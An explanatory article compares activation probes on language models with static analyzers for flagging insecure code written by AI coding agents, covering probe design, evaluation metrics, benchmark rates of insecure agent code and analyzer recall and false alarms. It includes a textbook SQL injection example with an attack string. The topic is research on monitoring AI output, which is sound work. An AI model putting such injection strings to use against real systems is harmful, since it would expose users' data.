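# Could a model's internal activations flag insecure code from AI agents better than static analyzers?

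## What does each kind of check look at, and how is it scored?

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can use, for example to read a private database, and insecure code is code that contains one. For decades, programmers have searched for vulnerabilities with static analyzers, programs that examine code without running it and flag possible flaws. These tools now have more code to check because AI coding agents, language models that write and edit software on a person's instructions, generate code faster than developers can review it (Lbath and Amini, 2026, *REVA*).

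A newer proposal uses the language model itself. As a model reads or writes text, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called its activations. If those numbers differ in a regular way between insecure and safe code, a small program can read them and raise an alert or give a risk score. Any system that does this is an activation monitor. Both kinds of check start from the same code, but an activation monitor relies on whatever the model learned in training instead of the human-written rules that a static analyzer applies.

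### One flaw and its repair

The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is the standard list of types of software flaw. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, distinguishes a CWE from a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which is a single disclosed vulnerability and carries one or more CWE labels. Number 89 on the list is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs address databases, and MITRE's *CWE-89*, the official entry, describes the flaw as building an SQL command from outside input without neutralizing the characters that could change the command. This short Python function contains it:

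```python
def find_account(request, cursor):
    email = request.GET["email"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE email = '%s'" % email
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The function takes an email address from a web request and pastes it between two quotation marks in the command. This works for an ordinary address. But a visitor who types `' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true of every row, so the function returns every account. According to MITRE, a single attack string compromised a large number of web servers in 2008, across many different programs.

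The repaired version hands the address to the database library separately:

```python
def find_account(request, cursor):
    email = request.GET["email"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE email = %s"
    cursor.execute(query, (email,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

Here `%s` is a placeholder, and the library quotes the value if needed. CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, which documents a rule in GitHub's static analyzer, recommends this fix. The two versions differ by a few characters and behave the same for every honest user.

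### What a static analyzer does with the function

A typical analyzer converts source code into a structured form, such as a syntax tree or a graph of how data moves through the code. It then searches that structure for code that breaks one of the analyzer's rules (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*). Each rule covers one type of flaw. The three Java analyzers in that study had 325 to 618 rules each.

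The simplest rules match patterns. Bandit is a free analyzer for Python, and its documentation page *B608* describes a SQL injection rule that looks for strings that resemble SQL and are used in some form of string building. The third line of the vulnerable function matches because the `%` operator after the string inserts a variable into it. The repaired function has no such operator, so the rule does not match. Bandit gives this kind of match low confidence, or medium if the string is built inside the call to `execute`.

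Pattern matching is fast, but it can flag safe code and miss unsafe code. If the second line were `email = "admin@example.org"`, no attacker could influence the query, but the third line would still match. *CWE-89*, a page of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Python guide, reports that Bandit flags a query built in one statement but misses the same query when the programmer builds it over two lines.

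More elaborate rules follow data through the program, which is usually called taint tracking. In the documentation of Semgrep, another widely used analyzer, a source is a place where untrusted data enters, a sink is a call that is dangerous if such data reaches it, and a sanitizer is an operation that makes the data safe. In the vulnerable function, the source is `request.GET["email"]`. The analyzer marks `email` as tainted, then marks `query` as tainted because the `%` operator builds it from `email`, and warns when `query` reaches the sink, `cursor.execute`. In the repaired function, the address also reaches `execute`, but as a parameter, so the text of the command stays untainted. A rule can be very short, such as the example in the documentation of Pyre, a Python checker from Meta, which has the source `UserControlled`, the sink `SQL` and a message to print.

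Taint tracking removes the false alarm on the constant address and catches the query assembled over two lines. How well it works depends on how far the analyzer can follow the data and which libraries it has descriptions of. Semgrep's standard version tracks taint only within one function, and tracking it across functions requires the paid version. In *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a thread on CodeQL's GitHub issue tracker, a user reported a query that Bandit had flagged and CodeQL had not. The reply was that a suspicious string is harmless unless user-controlled data flows into it and the string flows to a place that executes it. According to the same reply, CodeQL also had no model of the pandas data library, which was at least one reason for the miss. Language features or libraries that the analyzers did not handle caused 101 of the 350 confirmed and fixed analyzer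 errors that Cui and colleagues examined.

Better engineering can close many of these gaps but not all of them. Suppose a perfect analyzer always gave an answer, flagged every program that can run an injectable query and flagged nothing else. If the vulnerable function were placed after any program P that contains no database code, the query would run only if P finished, so the analyzer's verdict on the combined program would settle whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle this for every P, so the perfect analyzer cannot exist. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains the general result, due to Turing and Henry Rice, that all interesting properties of a program's behavior are undecidable, so automated reasoning about them must approximate. *Static Analysis* (2024), a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, lists whether an SQL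 string comes from a tainted source as one of these undecidable questions.

An analyzer that always answers must therefore miss some flaws, raise some false alarms, or do both. A tool can trivially avoid missing flaws by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. The textbook terms for these two properties, "sound" and "complete", are best avoided because their usage varies. In the Maryland slides, a sound analysis misses nothing, while in slides from Lund University, it raises no false alarms. The proof also covers activation monitors, because a language model with a classifier attached is still a program that takes in code and outputs a verdict. Using activations might shift the balance between the two kinds of error, but it cannot eliminate both.

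### What an activation monitor does with the function

A language model first splits the function into tokens, short pieces of text such as `SELECT` or `email`, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network known as an MLP, which transforms the result. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, write out the process, which in simplified form is

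new vector = old vector + output of attention + output of MLP

The running sum is called the residual stream, and *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on software for running probes, describes it as the standard place to probe. It has one vector per token after each layer, so a 60-token function in an 80-layer model produces 4,800 vectors.

In models that write text from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vectors for the second line of `find_account` are therefore identical in the vulnerable and repaired versions. The vectors can differ only from the quotation mark before `%s` onward, so the monitor has to detect the difference from those.

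The commonest tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors of one layer. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A standard formula then squeezes the total *s* into a score between 0 and 1:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,  score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

As an invented example, suppose the vector has only three entries, the weights are 1, −2 and 0.4, and the constant is −1. If the vulnerable function gives the vector (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), the sum is 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.4 and the score is 0.80. If the repaired function gives (0.2, −0.1, 0.5), the sum is −0.4 and the score is 0.40. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 flags only the vulnerable function.

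To set the weights, researchers run the model over many functions labeled insecure or safe, save the vectors, and adjust the weights until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. The language model itself does not change. A function has many tokens and the monitor needs one score, so the designer must choose how to combine the tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several methods, including the average over all tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, and an average whose weights the probe learns. The designer also chooses which layer to read. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80 in their main model, and Wiryadi picked a layer and a way of combining tokens separately for each of five models.

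Probes began as a diagnostic for finding out what information a simple classifier can recover from a model's activations. Their use as safety monitors is more recent, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. Activations are a fixed function of the text that went into the model, so they cannot contain information about the code that the text lacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states this limit as a formal proposition. If `find_account` were safe only because another file filters the address first, and the model had not read that file, no probe could recover that fact. A probe can still make detection easier, because the model may already have turned the text into a form that a weighted sum can classify.

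Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, needs no security labels during training. It is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. The hope is that each direction, called a feature, responds to one recognizable concept. Wendlinger and colleagues note that the autoencoder doesn't provide descriptions of its features, so people must work out what each one represents.

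It matters a good deal which model's activations the monitor reads. The writer, the model that produces the code, computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them takes almost no extra compute, and an alert could in principle come before the function is finished. The writer has also processed the user's request and the rest of the conversation. A probe on the writer can be trained using code the writer did not produce. Wendlinger and colleagues derived their security direction from handmade pairs of secure and insecure snippets, and *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) trained probes on a code-generating model's activations as it processed vulnerable and secure samples from a dataset.

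A reviewer is a second model that reads the finished code. Wiryadi used one because the most widely used coding agents are closed, so customers get their text but not their activations. A team can still run an open model over that text and probe the open model. This requires an extra pass through a model, and the reviewer has only the context it is given. Lbath and Amini's prompt adds a description of the threats to the surrounding module, Semgrep's findings and the places that call the function. Their probe then reads four layers in a single pass, and the reviewer generates no text.

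### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose a check examines 1,000 functions, of which 50 are insecure. These counts are invented:

| | Insecure | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of units that are insecure, is 5%. Recall is the share of insecure units that the check flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of safe units that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of alerts that are right (40 of 135, or about 30%), and the remaining 70% is the false alarm share. A developer who works through the alerts sees the false alarm share, which is much higher than the false positive rate because the base rate is low and most units are safe.

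Papers on probes also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Accuracy in the table is 89.5%, but a check that flags nothing would score 95%. Accuracy is informative mainly on test sets with equal numbers of insecure and safe units, where guessing gives 50%.

The literature on static analysis often uses "false positive rate" for the share of warnings that are wrong. Here, "false alarm share" means that quantity, and "false positive rate" means the share of safe units flagged, as Lbath and Amini define it. The two can differ greatly. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 96% of the warnings from a group of analyzers were spurious. For example, an analyzer might issue 1,000 warnings, each on a different function, in a program with 100,000 safe functions. If 960 of the warnings were wrong, its false alarm share would be 96% and its false positive rate just under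 1%. Comparing that 96% with a probe's false positive rate of 10% would make the analyzer look far worse, even though it flagged safe functions about a tenth as often.

According to the Lund slides, recall is usually impossible to determine because nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real program. Published figures therefore measure recall only on collections of known flaws.

A probe gives a score, and its recall and false positive rate both depend on the threshold. AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random insecure unit scores higher than a random safe one. The 50 insecure and 950 safe functions above form 47,500 insecure-safe pairs, and AUC is the fraction of those pairs in which the insecure function scores higher. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and scoring every insecure function above every safe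 one gives 1.

A probe with a high AUC can still miss most cases when its false positive rate is kept low. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes looked for conversations with serious real-world stakes, found an average AUC above 0.95 for one type of probe on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the cases. A static analyzer usually has no adjustable threshold, or only a coarse one like Bandit's confidence levels, so a fair comparison sets the monitor to the analyzer's false positive rate and then compares recall. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that it takes at least 59 independent safe examples to set any threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence.

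### The paired test

A classifier can score well on a collection of insecure and safe functions without responding to the flaws. If most of the insecure functions are long and handle network traffic, a probe that responds to length or networking will appear to detect vulnerabilities. The paired test guards against this by comparing each vulnerable function with its own repaired version, which keeps project, purpose and style nearly the same. In one pair from SVEN, a public dataset on Hugging Face, the repair of an SQL injection only changes `% game` to `, (game,)`.

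The stricter of the two ways to score a pair requires a separate verdict on each function. Lbath and Amini do this with the 435 test pairs in PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, and count four outcomes: both verdicts right, both functions flagged, both cleared, or both verdicts wrong. Flipping a coin for each verdict would put about a quarter of the pairs in each group. This scoring exposes a detector that relies on length or topic, because such a detector tends to flag both functions or clear both.

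The lenient way asks only which of the two functions has the higher score. Wiryadi calls the result the paired win-rate: the share of pairs in which the vulnerable function scores above its repair, where guessing gives 50%. This is a much easier task than judging one function alone, as two invented pairs make plain:

| | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0.62 | 0.58 |
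| Function B | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The probe ranks both pairs correctly, for a win-rate of 100%, but no threshold classifies all four versions correctly. At 0.60 the monitor misses the flaw in B, and at 0.33 it catches both flaws but also flags the repaired version of A. Something about A, perhaps its length or its subject, makes it score higher than B overall. This difference cancels out when two versions of the same function are compared, but it can cause errors when a function is scored alone.

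In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on C functions, both in pairs and in isolation. They took the average difference between vulnerable and repaired functions as a direction in the activations, and the vulnerable version scored higher along it in 87–88% of pairs in their main dataset. When a probe judged functions in isolation, the AUC peaked at about 0.65. A simple statistical model shows how both results can hold. In it, functions' scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 for reasons unrelated to security, and a flaw raises the score by 0.57 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both spreads follow a bell curve, the flaw raises the score in 87% of pairs, but a random vulnerable function outscores a random safe one only 65% of the time.

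Melo and colleagues caution that, even when the win-rate is high, their direction may partly reflect what edited code looks like in general. Separating this from vulnerability would require comparable pairs from ordinary rewrites, which are scarce for C. They did test whether length could explain the results, since vulnerable functions in their main dataset were 20% longer on average. Removing the effect of length left the AUC for isolated functions nearly unchanged.

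Pairs do occur in practice, and Melo and colleagues point to code review, where a monitor could compare the code before and after a proposed change and report whether the edit moved the score toward the riskier side. A function that an agent has just written from scratch has no earlier version to compare with, so the monitor needs a threshold that holds across unrelated functions. Wiryadi, whose main results are win-rates, names building such a threshold as the main step left before deployment.

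## How often do AI agents write insecure code?

Published estimates of how often AI-written code is insecure run from under 3% to nearly 90%. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. Some gave agents a set of tasks and tested the results. Others scanned files that programmers had credited to an AI tool, or scanned commits and pull requests, which are sets of changes to an existing project. The relevant base rate for a monitor that scores one function at a time is the share of ordinary functions that are insecure, which none of these studies measures directly.

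### Benchmark tasks

The oldest figure, which is still widely cited, comes from Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021). In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, they tested GitHub Copilot, which then completed code as a programmer typed. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, collected up to 25 completions for each, and found that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. But they designed every program so that a naive completion could contain a particular flaw, checked only for that flaw, and did not test whether the code worked. The 40% figure therefore applies to an early model on tasks where security mistakes are easy to make.

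Later benchmarks also test whether the code works, since a program that does nothing is trivially secure. CWEval, a set of short tasks in five programming languages, checks whether each answer works and whether it has one specific flaw. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, ran three open models on CWEval before training probes on their activations. Across the three models and five languages, between 27% and 65% of the working answers had the flaw. Trivial changes to the prompt can make the code insecure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led a model to leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder.

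Coding agents usually work inside a large project, so *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks that tests them in that setting. Each task is a feature that a human developer once implemented insecurely and someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature from the project, asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security, and ran hidden functional and security tests on the result. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that a newer setup, the agent program OpenCode with GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93% of the SusVibes tasks and the security tests on 28%. At least 69% of its working solutions were therefore insecure.

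*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest test of recent agents, LSCBench, which has 450 tasks in seven languages. Each of 150 real vulnerabilities is the basis for three tasks, in which the agent fills in the affected functions, writes whole files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project. Six agents produced working code on 74% to 91% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. The table gives one result from each benchmark, plus a second LSCBench run in which the researchers added a sentence asking for secure code.

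| Benchmark | Model or agent | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Python tasks | Qwen3-Coder | 88% | 56% | 36% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| LSCBench | Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| LSCBench with reminder | Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

Insecure code from an agent typically looks finished. Wu and colleagues describe a task in which Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java application's import function, which reads settings from an uploaded archive. The agent wrote the code, compiled the project and wrote 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file choose which Java classes the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe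 loader and passed.

These rates depend heavily on the tasks. *PRECEPT* (2026), a paper on teaching agents security principles, reports results for the same agent on two benchmarks. On SeCodePLT, where the code to write averages about eight lines, 81% to 98% of the working code was secure, depending on the guidance the agent received. On 48 SusVibes tasks, the range was 10.5% to 13.5%. The gap between the two benchmarks is roughly 70 points or more, compared with nine points between the best and worst agents on LSCBench.

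SusVibes contains only features that a person had already implemented insecurely. Wu and colleagues selected even more strongly for difficulty. They ranked public vulnerabilities by the size of the fix and of the project, took the hardest in each language, and favored severe types of flaw in the final selection. Unlike newly invented functions, tasks from real projects also have a vulnerable original, which the models may have seen in training and could copy. Security experts audited 20 failed attempts per agent and found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did this more than any other model.

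These benchmarks can also undercount insecure code. Their security tests check for the known vulnerability, so a solution that avoids it can pass with a different flaw.

### Files in public projects

A second group of studies starts from code that people kept. Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and selected 733 Python and JavaScript files for *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*. They ran CodeQL on all the files, plus Bandit on the Python and ESLint on the JavaScript, then checked the warnings by hand. They found security weaknesses in 27.3% of the files overall, with 29.5% of the Python files and 24.2% of the JavaScript files affected. Wiryadi cites this range as a reason for building an activation probe.

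The "snippets" that Fu and colleagues studied were files with a median of 74 lines and an average of 181, so a typical one could hold several functions. Their definition of a weakness is also broad, and many of the weaknesses they counted would not count as vulnerabilities. The most common type, at 18% of the total, was the use of insufficiently random numbers, which matters when generating a password but matters little in a dice game. The list also includes dead code and calls with the wrong number of arguments.

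Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, used a similar search in February 2024 and found a rate less than half as high. Of 7,117 files, 12.1% had at least one CodeQL alert that mapped to a CWE. Rates for the two main tools, ChatGPT and Copilot, were 16–19% in Python, about 9% in JavaScript and 3–7% in TypeScript. They used one analyzer per file, while Fu and colleagues used two, and they did not report checking the alerts by hand. Both samples include only code whose authors credited an AI tool, which may overrepresent hobby and classroom projects, and most of the code in both predates agents that edit whole projects.

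Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, identified AI-written code without such credits by combining five existing detectors of AI-generated text into one detector for code. They applied it to more than 7,000 code changes linked to disclosed vulnerabilities and attributed over 75% of the vulnerabilities to humans. Because this is a share of known vulnerabilities, it doesn't show how often AI-written code is insecure. The detector is also too inaccurate to attribute vulnerabilities reliably. Its published precision and recall, on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, imply that it labeled about 29% of the human files as AI-written. With that error rate, the study could have attributed a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI even if people had written all the code.

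### Commits and pull requests

The lowest figures come from agents' contributions to established open-source projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five agents with human pull requests from projects the agents also worked on. Of the 8,933 pull requests in the security analysis, 2.9% of the agents' and 4.6% of the humans' added at least one line that matched a list of insecure patterns, such as a password written into the code. Agents may have received easier and better-specified tasks, so this does not show that they write safer code than people.

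The results also varied between agents, from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. Size probably explains part of this difference, because a longer change has more places for a match. The median Claude Code request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 to 96 for the other groups.

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 4,762 agent pull requests that people had accepted or rejected without discussion. Nearly all came from OpenAI's Codex. The researchers ran Semgrep on each Python project before and after the change, and the number of security findings stayed the same in 98.5% of cases. The number can also stay the same when a request removes one flaw and adds another, so the remaining 1.5% is not the share that introduced a flaw.

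In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analyzers before and after 302,600 commits by AI assistants. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue of any kind, which is an upper limit on the share in which the analyzers found a new security problem. Of all the issues, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but not less secure. The rest were security problems and ordinary bugs.

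Kraishan's data end in July 2025, so they describe agents at least a year older than those on LSCBench. But the rates are also low partly because pattern matching on changed lines cannot detect most of the flaws that the benchmarks test for. About half of 30 SusVibes tasks examined in *PRECEPT* required knowledge of how the project enforces security, such as the permission rules of the Wagtail content management system. A function that returns a page to whoever requests it may be correct in one project and a vulnerability in another, depending on whether the calling code has already checked permissions, and there may be no suspicious line in either case.

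In the LSCBench results, agents produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts at tasks about memory safety, but in only 0.7% of attempts at tasks about information exposure. Wu and colleagues point out that a bounds check is part of writing the code well, whereas the specification never states which data a response may reveal. Pearce and colleagues excluded flaws that depend on code outside the file.

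### When the labels come from an analyzer

If researchers define insecure code as code that an analyzer flags, the resulting rate measures the analyzer as well as the code. With a true base rate *b*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the flagged share is

flagged share = R × b + F × (1 − b)

which rearranges to

b = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

CodeQL flagged 12.1% of the files in Schreiber and Tippe's study. If it catches half of the insecure files, the true share of insecure files is about 5% if it also flags 10% of the safe ones, but about 23% if it flags only 1% of them. The researchers had no independent labels to distinguish between these cases.

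Checking alerts by hand, as Fu and colleagues did, can reduce false alarms but cannot recover missed flaws, because the reviewers looked only where a tool had raised a warning. Even the study by Pearce and colleagues is partly circular, because they took some of their scenarios from CodeQL's documentation and used CodeQL to judge the answers wherever possible. This favors flaws that CodeQL can recognize.

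Labels from a static analyzer cannot show whether an activation monitor outperforms that analyzer. On a test set that CodeQL labeled, CodeQL would score 100% recall and 100% precision by construction, so a probe could at best tie it. If the probe found a real flaw that CodeQL had missed, the scoring would count it as a false alarm. A probe trained on these labels would also learn to imitate CodeQL, including its mistakes.

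SusVibes and LSCBench avoid this circularity with security tests that run the program. Wu and colleagues accepted a test only if the original vulnerable code failed it and the repaired code passed. Many of the tests they inherited from an earlier dataset searched the source text, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. Their experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

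### From a task to an ordinary function

A rate per benchmark task overstates the rate per ordinary function for two reasons. The first is that each solution contains many functions, and a vulnerability affects only a few of them. The reference solutions in SusVibes average 175 lines, or about nine functions, assuming 20 lines per function throughout. If 79% of working solutions contain one or two flawed functions, then 9% to 18% of the functions are insecure. The largest LSCBench tasks average 4,120 lines, or about 206 functions, and the known vulnerability affects about three of them. Even if 70% of solutions contain it, it affects only about 1% of the functions.

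The second reason is that most functions offer little opportunity for a vulnerability. A function that formats a date or adds up a column rarely handles anything an attacker controls. The base rate for ordinary code is roughly

base rate = share of functions where a flaw is possible × share of those the agent gets wrong

No study here measures the first factor. If an agent got half of those functions wrong, the base rate would be 5% if the first factor were one in ten and 1% if it were one in fifty.

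The file counts give similar numbers. Schreiber and Tippe's scan covered about 1.24 million lines, or about 62,000 functions if each has 20 lines. CodeQL reported 4,241 CWE findings in 861 files. Between 1.4% and 6.9% of functions would be affected, depending on whether the findings in each file all fall in one function or each fall in a different one. These findings are still unconfirmed alerts, so the uncertainty in the formula above applies here too.

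### Base rates for the later calculations

Three values cover the plausible range:

- **25%** is close to a measured rate, the 27.3% that Fu and colleagues found, but that rate is per file and includes minor weaknesses. For single functions it is a high assumption, suited to code that handles logins, uploads or database queries.
- **5%** is an assumption for mixed application code. It lies within the 1.4% to 6.9% from the conversion of Schreiber and Tippe's counts, and between the measured rates of 12.1% per file and 2.9% per pull request.
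- **1%** is an assumption for routine code, where few functions touch untrusted data.

The benchmark rates of 70% and above stay out of the range, since they apply to tasks that researchers selected for a known vulnerability.

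## How much do static analyzers catch, and how often are they wrong?

In tests on real, disclosed vulnerabilities, the best single analyzer flagged 13% to 53%. The figure depends largely on what the researchers counted as a catch, because a tool can flag the right function for the wrong reason. Most warnings are also false alarms. The share is around half for a good tool on small test programs and more than 90% in some company code.

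### Recall on disclosed vulnerabilities

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free analyzers and an unnamed commercial one on 27 open-source programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Its most lenient measure counted a vulnerability as found if a tool raised any warning in at least one affected function. The commercial tool did best on this measure, finding 53%. That fell to 30% when the warning also had to name the right broad class of flaw, and to 20% when every affected function needed such a warning. CodeQL and Flawfinder, the best free tools, each found a little under 30% on the lenient measure. CodeQL's figure includes a zero for one group of programs, with 59 of the vulnerabilities, because it had produced no results for that group after more than two weeks.

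Results for Java are lower. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, tested seven free tools on 165 programs, each with one known vulnerability. They counted a vulnerability as found only if the tool gave a warning in the vulnerable function and a manual check then confirmed that the warning named the right type of flaw. Horusec, the best tool, found 21 of the 165 (12.7%), and CodeQL found 11.

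The same tools did much better on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 artificial Java test cases. But artificial tests are a poor guide even to which tool is best. Contrast had the best combined score for recall and precision on the benchmark, 84%, yet it found only one of the 165 real vulnerabilities.

Analyzers often run during code review, before a change enters the project. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet et al., 2024) tested five free tools on 815 C and C++ commits that had contributed to vulnerabilities. Flawfinder, which only matches patterns in the text, raised a warning in at least one vulnerable function for 52% of the commits. The table compares the best tool in each study on the two measures that all three studies share.

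| Study | Any warning in a vulnerable function | Warning of the right broad class |
|---|---|---|
| Lipp and colleagues, C programs | 53% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues, Java programs | 28% | 17% |
| Charoenwet and colleagues, C and C++ commits | 52% | 38% |

The code in these studies predates today's coding agents, so applying the figures to agents' code assumes that its flaws are about as easy to detect as those in code written by people.

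### Right function, wrong reason

Charoenwet and colleagues also examined a sample of 400 of the 7,564 warnings that the five tools raised inside vulnerable functions. Only 7% concerned the vulnerability, 76% were unrelated to it, and 17% matched either the line or the flaw but not both. Many of the hits in the first column of the table are therefore coincidences. The vulnerable functions in a typical commit had 114 lines in total, so a tool could easily raise an unrelated warning in one of them.

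Running the tools on repaired code can also expose such coincidences. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested them on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2025, half vulnerable and half repaired. A tool counted as flagging a snapshot if it raised at least one security warning in the files the repair changed. The most recent CodeQL release in the study flagged 20.7% of the vulnerable snapshots and 21.3% of the repaired ones. Semgrep flagged 46.5% and 47.9%, respectively. One release of Infer, Meta's analyzer, did best, flagging 10.2% of the vulnerable snapshots and 5.1% of the repaired ones. When the study ranked snapshots by number of warnings, the seven tool versions had AUCs between 0.495 and 0.526, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

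For example, the repair for a vulnerability in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, made the program reject an empty length header. One CodeQL release raised an overflow warning elsewhere in the same file before the repair, and raised the same warning seven lines further down afterward. The scoring counted these as one hit and one false alarm, although neither warning was related to the vulnerability.

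Between its 2021 and 2026 releases, CodeQL's recall and false positive rate in this test both rose from 7% to 21%. The newer release therefore raised more warnings but was no better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code.

This test is hard for any tool because a repair may change only two lines in a file of several thousand, and a warning on the repaired file may correctly point to a different flaw. Li and colleagues ran a narrower version that counted a warning only if it identified the right type of flaw in the right function. After the repair, SpotBugs with its security plug-in still reported 16 of the 17 vulnerabilities it had found. CodeQL still reported 5 of 11, and Horusec 6 of 21.

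### False alarms

*CASTLE* (2025), a benchmark by Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, measures both missed flaws and false alarms on the same code. Security experts wrote 250 C programs averaging 42 lines. Of these, 150 contain exactly one flaw and 100 contain none. The last column below shows the false positive rate per program, calculated from the published counts.

| Tool | Recall | False alarm share | Safe programs flagged |
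|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 29% | 52% | 21% |
| SonarQube | 29% | 76% | 32% |
| Semgrep | 23% | 66% | 27% |
| Coverity | 21% | 67% | 14% |
| Cppcheck | 13% | 32% | 0% |
| Clang Analyzer | 9% | 13% | 1% |

Cppcheck flagged no safe programs, but it still had false alarms because a warning on a vulnerable program also counts as false if it doesn't identify the actual flaw. The two tools with the fewest false alarms also found the fewest flaws. At the other extreme, CodeThreat raised 1,101 false alarms and found 24 flaws.

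These false alarm shares are lower than a developer would see, because 60% of the CASTLE programs are vulnerable. If CodeQL had the same recall and false positive rate on 1,000 units of code, 5% of them insecure, it would flag about 15 of the 50 insecure units and about 200 of the 950 safe ones. Its false alarm share would rise from 52% to 93%.

Company records are consistent with this. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings from the in-house analyzer of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Of 433 warnings that developers and reviewers had judged, 76% were false. The share was above 90% when it included cases the researchers had dropped because the surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable. The tool covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and its designers chose to accept more false warnings in order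 to miss fewer problems.

The false positive rate per function, the figure to set beside a monitor's, is harder to find. Lipp and colleagues did not measure it directly, but they recorded how many functions each tool flagged. Only 223 of the 55,203 functions contained a known vulnerability, so the flagged share is almost the same as the false positive rate. The differences and ratios they report between tools imply a flagged share of roughly 5% for Flawfinder and 15% for the commercial tool. In the terms used for monitors:

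- Flawfinder had a recall of almost 30% at a false positive rate of about 5%.
- The commercial tool had a recall of 53% at a false positive rate of about 15%.

Both recall figures use the lenient measure, so they include coincidental hits. Even if the commercial tool had flagged all 223 affected functions, about 97% of the functions it flagged would have had no known vulnerability.

Flawfinder thus warned about vulnerable functions several times as often as about ordinary ones, whereas the tools that Tang and colleagues tested barely distinguished vulnerable code from repaired code. These results are compatible because a pattern matcher can recognize functions that do something risky, such as copying memory, but usually cannot determine whether the programmer did it safely. Length may also explain part of Flawfinder's result, since long functions collect more warnings.

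### Where the errors come from

Static analyzers rarely miss a vulnerability because they have no rule for it. Li and colleagues examined the 117 Java vulnerabilities that all seven tools missed, and found only three for which no tool had a relevant rule. For at least 90, a rule existed but did not work on the code in question. They judged the other 24 hard for static analysis in general. These included flaws that let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, which a tool could detect only by working out numerical limits through loops.

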